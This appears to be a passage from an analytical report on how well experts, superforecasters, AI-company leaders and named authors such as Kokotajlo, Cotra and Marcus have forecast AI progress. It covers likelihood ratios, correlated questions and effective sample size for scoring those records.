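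If Naam is right, high benchmark scores overstate how close AGI is, and the LEAP panel's errors in forecasting them matter less for its AGI dates. But Naam is criticising the short-timeline camp's extrapolations and doesn't compare the real-work data with what the LEAP panellists expected, so his article doesn't show that they were right about anything.

The fifth LEAP wave, published in February 2026, asked when AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench, a running benchmark of forecasting accuracy. This question has a provisional outcome. Good Judgment, the company that organises superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the Forecasting Research Institute's summary had made them sound more bullish than its full report did. By July the institute thought AI had probably caught up. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with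 superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that tests cannot tell the best systems from the superforecasters. This is weaker than showing that they are equal, and the institute warns that the results may shift as more questions resolve.

### The question about other panellists

The best-known number from LEAP's first wave was a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question didn't ask for a probability. The institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030 and asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would, at that time, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outdoes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own.

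The institute first reported the average answers as probabilities: 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure of it. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may give that candidate an 80% chance of winning.

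Some algebra shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Let *P* be a panellist's probability that the rapid scenario will really be the best match. Suppose a fraction *a* of the panel would choose it in that case, and a fraction *b* would choose it anyway if it were not. The panellist's expected share is

*aP* + *b*(1 − *P*)

If *a* is 80% and *b* is 10%, an answer of 23% implies that *P* is about 19%. If *b* is 20%, because optimists on the panel judge generously, the same answer implies that *P* is 5%. The answer equals *P* only if the whole panel would judge correctly. Some panellists may also have given the most likely share instead of the expected one, which would change the conversion.

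A co-author of the report defended asking panellists to predict one another's answers, because the institute can score those predictions even without an objective measure of "rapid progress". The institute nevertheless corrected the wording in both the report and its announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* still uses the earlier reading, giving "23% odds".

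A critic also objected that even the slow scenario was close to AGI. In it, AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots make coffee in some modern homes. But the author reported that some panellists believed this scenario had already arrived. The author replied that panellists only had to pick the nearest match, so anyone who expected less progress could still choose "slow". That is reasonable, but it means the 28% includes people who expect almost nothing to change.

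LEAP's AGI question does ask for a genuine probability, though one about the panel's opinion.

### AI researchers surveyed in December 2024

LEAP hand-picks its experts, while AI Impacts has surveyed a large part of the research field four times since 2016. It published the latest round in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, AI Impacts wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 10% replied, and after removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses.

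The median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2042. It had been 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

Three revisions toward earlier dates suggest that the researchers kept expecting too little progress. A forecaster who expects to move the date earlier next year should move it now, and if nothing unexpected happens, each year without AGI should push the median slightly later. This is only suggestive, because different people answered each time and many new researchers joined the field during a boom. The predicted dates are also still in the future, so they haven't been shown wrong.

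The published median also depends on the analysts' judgement. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts choose how to fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. Suppose one researcher gives 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2045, and another gives 10% by 2060 and 50% by 2100. Averaging their curves gives a median around 2050, while averaging their two medians gives a date in the late 2060s.

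Question wording made a bigger difference. The median date was 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for the automation of all occupations, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so wide. The first date falls between the two camps, and the second falls well within the long camp. AI Impacts also thinks the survey under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues it sampled.

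### A Millennium Prize Problem, 28 years early?

The survey also asked about narrower milestones, one of which may already have been reached. According to Todd, the researchers' median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI system had solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

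Nobody has formally validated the result, and Todd thinks that could take several years. The Clay Institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before it awards the prize. Todd also credits AI with solving hundreds of other open problems by October, but that count comes from OpenAI.

If the solution stands, the researchers' median of 2054 was about 28 years too late. But they may still have given a breakthrough by 2026 a small chance. If they thought it equally likely in every year until it came, their median would imply a chance of about 2.4% a year and about 4% by September 2026. Even Todd, who leans towards short timelines, considered it unlikely, giving it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

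The 2054 date also fits poorly with the rest of the survey, because it comes twelve years after the median date for machines doing every task better than people. This suggests that the researchers hadn't connected the two questions. Their answers don't strictly contradict each other, though, since human mathematicians haven't solved most of the Millennium problems either.

LEAP's experts came closer on a similar question in 2025, when the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. Part of the difference comes from the wording, because LEAP's question also counted solutions by people with substantial help from AI. On the 2040 forecast, a validated proof would favour the most optimistic quarter of LEAP's experts over the least optimistic quarter by at least 2.7 to 1 (81% to 30%). This holds even if mathematicians had to repair the proof, as long as AI had contributed a substantial part of it.

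## Public forecasts by named short- and long-timeline authors

No scores have been published for individual LEAP panellists, so comparisons between particular people have to rely on what they wrote. Well-known authors on both sides have put dates on their claims, and several have later assessed their own accuracy. Few of them gave probabilities, and they rarely answered the same questions as a rival, so their records can be examined case by case but are hard to score.

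### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems take over coding early in 2027 and become superintelligent within the year. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened. For each number, the group estimated a pace, which is 1 if reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. For example, the leading company in the scenario was worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication.

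The table gives some of the comparisons. The last row comes from Todd, who checked the scenario again in October 2026.

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's lead over US rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
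| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

Overall, the group put the pace at about 65%, but that figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. To keep those from dominating, the group averaged within categories first and got 58% to 66%. A plain average of the fifteen gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group's choice made its own scenario look worse, which is reassuring because the group was grading its own predictions.

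Two of the grades show how much room for judgement remained. METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace forecast by the group's April 2025 model. But the graph the group published with the scenario mistakenly showed a steeper line, and against that line growth was 0.66 times the forecast pace. A strict outsider would use 0.66, because readers saw that forecast.

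"Uplift" is how much AI speeds up AI companies' research. The newsletter Second Thoughts highlighted a figure of 17% for it, and an *AI 2027* author replied that the number was so low mostly because the group behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, had revised its estimate of the starting level. For example, the group might have believed in April 2025 that AI was making research 20% faster and forecast 35% by December, then learned that the true figures were about 5% in April and 20% in December. Uplift would have grown as much as forecast, but measured against the original numbers it would have made no progress. The group explained that when the scenario came out, METR had not yet published its trial of AI coding tools, in which experienced developers worked more slowly with the tools than without them. The mistake was therefore about the starting level rather than later growth, but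 a wrong starting level also makes the forecast date wrong.

In August the group graded the scenario again and put progress at 70% to 90% of its pace. Kokotajlo used 75%, which would bring the automated coder in mid-2027, while 60% would mean early 2028. Some of the improvement may come from a change of questions, because the group had dropped its older predictions, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. These included the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the SWE-bench Verified forecast had missed badly. The largest remaining error was the forecast about public concern over AI, which had not grown according to one survey. The scenario also had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the group thinks it would have heard if that had happened.

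The group graded the story's prose more loosely and found most of it on pace. It marked a passage as correct that said AI agents would be impressive in theory, unreliable in practice and struggling to find users. A reader gave only a B or B-minus to the claim that companies would update their models "frequently", because nobody had defined the word.

A pace below 1 doesn't count against the short-timeline camp, because *AI 2027* described the year its authors thought most likely, and their medians were later. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger version of the automated coder, was 2030 at the time. He now thinks that 2030 forecast looks better than the group's model, which gave December 2028.

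*AI 2027* forecasts superintelligence within 32 months of April 2025. Reaching AGI only in 2050 would mean progress at about 11% of that pace, far below the graded pace of 65% or 75%. This gap counts against the long camp only if the graded quantities measure progress towards AGI. Naam disputes that they do, arguing that *AI 2027* greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can do.

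### Kokotajlo's essay of 2021

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* as the sequel to *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay Kokotajlo posted in August 2021 that described the coming years one by one. According to Astral Codex Ten, a reader who didn't notice the date could take the essay for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after he posted it.

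Kokotajlo's essay is better evidence for the short camp than Lifland's scores are, because Kokotajlo's median was already about 2030 when he wrote it. It is still hard to say how much weight the essay deserves. It gives no probabilities to score, and the judgment of its accuracy comes from Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*. Nobody has graded its predictions the way Armstrong's volunteers graded Kurzweil's. Those volunteers counted about half as many successes as Kurzweil did.

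The essay's forecast that AI-powered propaganda would become a major force in politics was also a sizeable miss. Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* author's recent admission that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

The rest of the essay's forecasts also count for more if they were surprising in 2021. Most people at the time would have thought it bold to forecast chatbots with huge audiences. If researchers working on large language models already expected them, whatever their AGI dates, the essay sets Kokotajlo apart from the public but not from a well-informed person in the long camp. The essay also stops at 2026, before the years the camps mainly disagree about.

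### Dates from the AI companies

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. The review *2025 in AI predictions* marks this "False in the relevant sense" and adds that the number of lines is not a relevant metric. The verdict depends on how the forecast is read, because Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, or whether a line counts when an engineer plans it, checks it and rewrites half of it. If he meant his own company's code, the claim could be nearly true without having much practical effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated in a post that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would probably be less than twice as productive.

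AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also marks Amodei's claim as a miss. The site tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI, and by September 2026 it had settled five of eleven. The one hit was a forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other three misses were Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would soon be obsolete.

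The ledger's hit rate of one in five is low, but hit-or-miss grading treats a forecast that is a year early the same as one that is thirty years early. Todd looked at how late the predicted events were and judged the forecasts more favorably. He thinks company leaders were a little too optimistic, and that someone who took their "in six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. This is compatible with the low hit rate, since a leader whose predictions all came true a year late would score no hits.

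Choosing predictions by how much attention they received is also a poor method, because it favours dramatic claims with near dates, which come due first. It would leave out a researcher who quietly said in 2020 that AI wouldn't write working programs for decades. Altman wrote in January 2025 that we "may" see the first agents join the workforce that year, which is hard to call false. *AI 2027* describes 2025 in much the same way, with unreliable agents that have few users, and its authors marked that passage correct.

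Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was plausible. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's major predictions. It finds three on track, two open, two too early to judge and one clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade. It also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

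Anthropic's forecast will be the easiest to grade, because few forecasts by company leaders are as specific and its deadline is only months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's March 2025 advice to the US government, which said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The first criterion for "powerful AI" is intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The Redwood author doubted the forecast would come true, and knew of no other AI company with an official date.

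### Cotra's biological anchors

For several years the most influential long timeline came from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Her 2020 model, Bio Anchors, is the one Hadshar ran with the superforecasters' inputs. Cotra based its guesses at the computation needed on biology, such as the amount a human brain performs. Its median date for when a developer could afford that much was in the early 2050s.

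Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews Cotra's forecast using data Epoch AI has collected since. Growth in effective compute, the amount of computation developers can afford adjusted for better algorithms, is the product of several growth rates. Cotra came close on two of the most important, spending and the price of computation, and so in effect foresaw the construction of giant data centres. She ignored the length of training runs, which also grew. Her big mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, while Epoch's figure is about 200%, or a threefold gain each year.

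Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image-recognition programs. The computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She thought progress on such a narrow, well-defined task would overstate progress towards an economy-changing system, so she assumed a halving about every 32 months. Later research found the reverse. Methods improve much faster at the frontier, while matching an old program is an easy task on which researchers have already made most of the gains.

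Epoch estimates that physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow about 4.7-fold a year with Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, and 10.7-fold with Epoch's. If AGI needed a million times more effective compute than today's systems use, it would be about nine years away at the first rate and six at the second. The difference would be proportionally larger if AGI were further away.

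Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this input. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quoted the review's point that a seemingly complicated model can depend on one or two parameters. The point applies equally well to the AI Futures Project's model, which the commenter was discussing.

The evidence shows that one input to Cotra's forecast was far too low. Correcting it moves Cotra's date earlier, but does little to change long timelines that never depended on computation, such as those of many superforecasters in 2022. Cotra's date has not yet failed, since the 2050s are a long way off. Alexander writes in his review that dates beyond the 2040s now belong mostly to people who expect current methods to fail, and that even 2043, the date in Tom Davidson's 2023 revision, feels late. These are judgements about a disputed future, and Alexander belongs to the short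 camp's best-known project.

Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022. In December 2024 she registered checkable predictions for 2025 in a survey, and she later reviewed them on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her predictions were too high on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where OpenAI announced a jump from about 2% to 24% one week after she answered. Her revenue prediction was far too low. She expected the leading AI companies together to reach $17 billion a year, and they reached $30.5 billion. She suspects that the survey gave her too low a starting figure, $4.5 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Applying her growth rate to the higher figure gives about $24 billion, which would remove roughly half of the error.

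In 2025, both Cotra and *AI 2027* overestimated progress on at least one prominent benchmark and underestimated revenue. Sceptics of AI usually warn of the opposite, that test scores will outpace practical use.

### Gary Marcus

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is a prominent critic of the idea that larger language models will lead to AGI. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* did not specify a measure or a date, so readers can still argue about whether it was right. His later predictions are easier to check.

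Gary Marcus had a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about which of a list of hard tasks AI would manage by the end of 2027. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this correct, allowing only that AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task. The prediction had a clear deadline and came true, but it is weak evidence about which camp to trust, because Brundage's side of the bet didn't require AI to solve five tasks two years early. If Marcus gave his outcome 95% and a typical member of the short camp gave it 80%, the result favours him by about 1.2 to 1. He also said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved, which no result could have refuted.

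Marcus's worst miss so far is on mathematics. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's recent progress on open problems. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Fourteen months later OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, which mathematicians have yet to validate. Marcus gave no number, but his phrase suggests a probability of a few per cent at most, which would receive a very poor log score if the proof stands.

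Sceptics do better if forecasts of AI's progress are judged separately from forecasts of its effects on the world, as the political writer Richard Hanania does in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He thinks that people who said AI would improve very fast have clearly been right, but that the growth and job losses expected by people who said it would transform the world have not yet appeared. Sceptics such as Marcus have mixed records on AI's progress and good ones so far on its effects.

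### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the Mathematical Olympiad

Named opponents in the timelines debate have seldom put probabilities on the same event. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two founders of research on AI alignment, did so after a long argument in late 2021. Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive abruptly, while Christiano expected smoother progress and thought Yudkowsky's timelines too short. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives their probabilities that an AI built before the contest would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025, with his below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%.

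In July 2025 Google DeepMind's system scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is gold-medal standard. Christiano had given AI an 8% chance of winning gold and Yudkowsky 16%, so the result favours Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, or one bit of evidence. If no system had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84, or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano's forecast was almost the same as the experts' in the 2022 tournament, and Yudkowsky's was well above both the experts' and the superforecasters'.

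The wording leaves some room for dispute. The pair had been discussing the IMO Grand Challenge, whose rules required computer-checkable proofs and a public release of the program before the contest. DeepMind's system wrote its proofs in English and wasn't public. But Yudkowsky had objected to the release rule at the time and said he was forecasting whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, so he won by his own wording.

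Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem. Cotra notes that all the gold-medal systems of 2025 failed problem 6, which is usually the hardest. This result counts only slightly in Christiano's favour, because he had given failure a 96% chance.

In the spring of 2022 the Metaculus median for AGI moved sharply earlier, and Yudkowsky treated the change as other people belatedly catching up with him. A Metaculus forecaster complained that he was claiming a superior record without having entered any forecasts that could be scored. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had only claimed that one estimate was wrong, which doesn't require general forecasting skill. Yudkowsky had also written in late 2021 that timelines around 2050 were too long. Christiano agreed with the complaint. He thought Yudkowsky often cited his own foresight as a reason to dismiss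 other people's methods, and that anyone who says a method doesn't work should name a better one.

Even if scored, the Metaculus call would count for little. A well-made median should be about as likely to move earlier as later, so someone with no special insight would give an earlier move 50%. Even a forecaster who was certain of the direction would gain only a 2 to 1 likelihood ratio over that person. The move was also only a change in other people's opinion, like the horse-race judge in Elga's example learning that more spectators now agree with him, still without a photograph of the finish.

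### Todd's ranking

In October 2026 Todd ranked groups of forecasters by how well they had predicted AI progress over the previous eighteen months. He judged that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, that experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He considered *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts.

He placed himself among those whose forecasts were too slow, though ahead of most. He judged about three of the trend projections in his March 2025 article to be on track and three or four to be too slow. Three of his formal LEAP forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and the other two were too low, including the 23% he gave for LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026. His median revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 now looks too high.

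This ranking covers more people than the other accounts do, and Todd was open about his own errors, but it comes from an essay, not a scoring exercise. The order also varies by question. On METR's task lengths, for example, the superforecasters' median was slightly above the experts'. Todd has no list of the company leaders' forecasts to compare with the panel's, so the leaders' rank depends on which of their remarks he remembered. They would look worse if he had included Musk's claim about 2025.

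### Which authors people grade

People remember successful forecasts more readily than failed ones, which biases any comparison made today. If twenty people had each written an essay like Kokotajlo's in 2021, each with a 10% chance of looking prescient by luck, the chance that at least one would look prescient is about 88%. This bias matters less for *AI 2027* and Cotra's report, since both were famous before anyone could grade them. It matters a good deal for the 2021 essay and for Schmidt's forecast about mathematics, which few people would recall if it had failed.

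People also change camps, which distorts the comparison. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra in November 2026 as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and Christiano as saying that there is a reasonable chance of a catastrophe in six months. A list of long-timeline authors drawn up now will leave both of them out. It will consist of people whom the past few years did not persuade, and it will miss the long camp's most careful forecasters. Crediting the short camp with Cotra's and Christiano's old successes would distort the comparison further. Their changes of view are also not independent, because they are married and Cotra's 2020 report relied on Christiano for part of its evidence on algorithmic progress.

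A METR report on Anthropic set off the November alarm. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the company and concluded that its AI development, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Kokotajlo responded that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with updating in that direction but put full automation of AI research in 2027 at under 50%. He also wrote, "Past predictive failures are not what is important."

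Under Kelly's total evidence view, a reader who can examine the new evidence should do roughly that. Most readers can't, because Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary. They have to decide how far to trust METR's reading of it, and the past accuracy of the people interpreting it is one of the few things they can check.

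## Small samples, linked questions and the choice of questions

How much weight to give a record of past accuracy depends on how many separate surprises it contains and on who chose the questions. The four AI benchmark questions from the 2022 tournament make a good test case because the whole calculation can be done from the published probabilities.

### Four ratios and two possible weights

The four likelihood ratios from the XPT (2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7) multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But if all four results reflect one surprise about AI progress, they should count as one piece of evidence. A reasonable ratio for that evidence is the geometric mean of the four, about 2.8 to 1.

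Suppose one camp gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance and the other gives it 15%. If *w* is the weight on the first camp, the combined forecast is 0.15 + 0.45*w*.

| How the onlooker treats the four results | Odds for the first camp | Its weight | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 1 to 1 | 50% | 37.5% |
| As one event seen four times | 2.8 to 1 | 74% | 48% |
| As four independent events | 65 to 1 | 98.5% | 59% |

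The experts and superforecasters are only proxies for these camps, since both groups had long timelines in 2022. Anyone who uses the table to compare the camps assumes that the short camp would have beaten the long camp by as much as the experts beat the superforecasters.

The experts' forecasts are a reason to doubt the bottom row. If the four questions were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 500 chance that all four outcomes would happen, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. All four happened. Either the experts' probabilities were much too low on each question or the outcomes tend to happen together, and probably both are true.

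### Effective sample size

The effective sample size of a set of linked questions is the number of independent questions that would carry as much information. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives toy examples. If a hundred yes-or-no events always have the same outcome as each other, a contest organiser learns no more from observing all of them than from observing one. If the events come in blocks of five that always share an outcome, the hundred events carry as much information as twenty independent ones.

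Most real questions are only partly linked. Suppose *n* questions each produce a score with variance σ², and any two scores have correlation ρ. The variance of the average score is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. An average of *k* independent scores has variance σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

*k* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For the four benchmarks, the onlooker can raise the typical ratio of 2.8 to the power *k*.

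| Correlation between the four questions | Effective sample size | Odds for the experts | Combined forecast in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 65 to 1 | 59% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 14 to 1 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5 to 1 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.4 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 48% |

Four results are too few to measure the correlation, so the onlooker has to estimate it. A correlation above 0.5 seems reasonable, since general improvements in language models raised the scores on all four tests. That would put the odds between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1.

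Another of Frongillo and colleagues' examples is closer to the dispute about AI. A single hidden coin toss decides whether every event in a set has a 25% or a 75% chance of happening. Before the toss, the best possible forecast for each event is 50%. But that forecast will lose to someone who always says 25% or someone who always says 75%, depending on how the coin lands.

Suppose AI progress after 2022 was equally likely to be fast or slow, and 15 out of 20 benchmark forecasts come true if it is fast. In the fast world, multiplying the ratios of the forecasters' probabilities across the 20 questions favors someone who said 75% every time over someone who said 50% every time by about 14 to 1. But the second forecaster may have understood the situation perfectly. If so, they gave the fast world a 50% chance, and therefore gave that pattern of results half as much probability as the first forecaster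 did. Scoring their beliefs about all 20 results together would favor the first forecaster by only 2 to 1.

Answers to separate questions don't show which kind of forecaster someone is. Organisers could find out by asking for probabilities of combinations of outcomes, or by asking people to forecast again after each result. LEAP's repeated surveys allow a rough version of the second approach.

Linked questions also affect formal tests of forecasting skill. *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, used tests that assumed every question was independent. The paper acknowledges that this could lead to too much confidence that one forecaster is better than another, but it treats the wide range of subjects in its questions as some reassurance. That reassurance doesn't apply to a record made up only of AI questions.

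Correlation between forecasters, unlike correlation between questions, makes a comparison more precise. If one forecaster beats another by the same small margin on every question, a question-by-question comparison will show the difference, even if both their scores vary widely from question to question. This is a good reason to prefer records in which both camps answered the same questions.

### How long a record would need to be

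It is possible to work out in advance how quickly a set of questions should separate two forecasters. Suppose one gives an event probability *p*, the other gives it *q*, and the first is right. The expected log likelihood ratio is the average amount that one such question adds to the logarithm of the odds in the first forecaster's favour:

*D* = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

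Suppose the experts' average probability on the four benchmarks, 24.6%, were correct for each of a long series of questions, and the superforecasters gave each one their own average, 9.7%. Then

*D* = 0.246 × 0.931 − 0.754 × 0.180 ≈ 0.093

Odds of 20 to 1, which would put about 95% of the weight on the experts, require a total of ln 20 ≈ 3.00. At 0.093 per question, that takes about 32 questions.

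That figure is an average. If the experts were right, the odds would have reached 20 to 1 in their favour after 32 independent questions in only slightly more than half of cases, and the superforecasters would be ahead in about one case in six. If the superforecasters' 9.7% were the correct probability, it would take about 41 questions to reach 20 to 1 in their favour.

The number of questions needed to tell which of two forecasters is more accurate depends mostly on how far apart their forecasts are. If the higher forecast is right, it takes about six questions when the forecasts are 60% and 15%, and about 600 when they are 50% and 45%. A long list of questions on which the camps nearly agree is therefore less useful than a few on which they differ sharply.

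All these figures are for independent questions. As a set of linked questions grows, its effective sample size approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between questions. If ρ is 0.1, a thousand questions are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones. The effective sample size can't reach 32 if ρ is above about 0.03, and the correlation between questions about AI progress over the same two or three years is surely higher than that. Results from other periods can raise this limit, but more benchmarks from the same period can't.

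Frongillo and colleagues' own guarantee requires even more events. They prove that their method for choosing a winner will probably choose a good forecaster if it has enough events, and the number that guarantees this grows with the square of the block size. With blocks of four, it is sixteen times the number for independent events. This is an upper limit, so fewer may be enough, but an organiser who doesn't know how the questions are linked may need many more events than if they were independent.

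### One failure or several?

The strongest defence of forecasters who underestimated AI starts from the same reasoning. In November 2026, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten about his conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute. Some of the experts he spoke to saw no real problem, because events with a 5% chance should happen 5% of the time and AI's abilities tend to improve together. On this view, forecasters made one big correlated mistake between 2022 and 2026, and observers should expect some reversion to the mean later.

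Others told Alexander that the usual winning method, starting from historical frequencies and adjusting slightly, might do worse in AI than reasoning from big ideas such as scaling laws. He gave a recent example of a miss. Earlier in the summer, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. That September, OpenAI announced a Navier–Stokes proof, which is still unvalidated.

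The correlated-failure argument holds for questions that cover the same period, but it is weaker for questions that cover different periods. People who forecast in 2025 knew how wrong the forecasts of 2022 had been. If they made full use of that knowledge, their errors should have been unrelated to the earlier ones, because they would have corrected for any error they could predict. The XPT's scored questions had resolved by mid-2025, just as LEAP began, so the XPT's misses and LEAP's should count as at least two failures.

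Suppose, for illustration, that well-calibrated forecasters have a 10% chance of being surprised this badly in any one period, and forecasters who habitually underestimate progress have a 50% chance. Someone who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the forecasters habitually underestimate progress should raise that to about 36% after one such surprise and about 74% after a second in another period.

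Expecting reversion to the mean also assumes that there is a mean to revert to. In early 2025, Todd tended to forecast halfway between the old and new trends, which in effect assumed partial reversion, and he was wrong. He writes that he also gave too little weight to further acceleration, and that his forecasts improved once he had corrected his mistakes by the end of 2025. Progress may still slow down, but a run of underestimates doesn't by itself make an overestimate more likely.

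However, the timing of lists such as Todd's is a reason not to count every miss on them. The best score on a benchmark normally only goes up, so a forecast for the end of 2026 that is too low can be proved wrong in any month before then, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the year is over. The superforecasters' revenue forecast had proved too low by July, while Todd's, which looked too high in October, still had more than two months to run. The LiveCodeBench Pro and FrontierMath misses also involved forecasts for the end of 2026. A list made in October 2026 was therefore bound to include more underestimates than overestimates.

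This bias inflates the number of misses but can't explain their size, such as the 94% on FrontierMath against Todd's forecast of 32%.

A fairer test uses forecasts for a date that has passed. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast values for the end of 2025. Some also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
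|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity contest tasks | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

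On the five benchmarks, the ranges contained the outcome 81% of the time on average, almost exactly as often as they should have. (Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld result, so the 86% for that benchmark may be slightly out of date.) Half of these respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and as a group they weren't surprised by benchmark progress in 2025.

The survey's FrontierMath forecasts can be roughly compared with LEAP's. The survey's median for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, while most LEAP panellists, answering months later, expected lower scores even for the end of 2026. This suggests that the panel's miss could have been foreseen. But the survey's success was partly luck. People who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model were about 30% too low and people who answered afterwards were about 10% too high, so the overall median fell between the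 two.

The misses of 2025 and 2026 therefore count against the idea of a single correlated failure. Experts and superforecasters on LEAP made similar forecasts and missed together, so these misses don't increase the experts' lead. On FrontierMath, the gap was between the panel as a whole and people who expected the recent pace to continue.

### Thirty-eight questions or four

The choice of questions can matter as much as the links between them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found "overall performance parity" between experts and superforecasters on the 38 resolved XPT questions, but the experts did clearly better on the four AI benchmarks. In the example of the two invented camps, an onlooker who uses all 38 questions stays at 37.5%, while one who uses only the four benchmarks moves to 48% or more.

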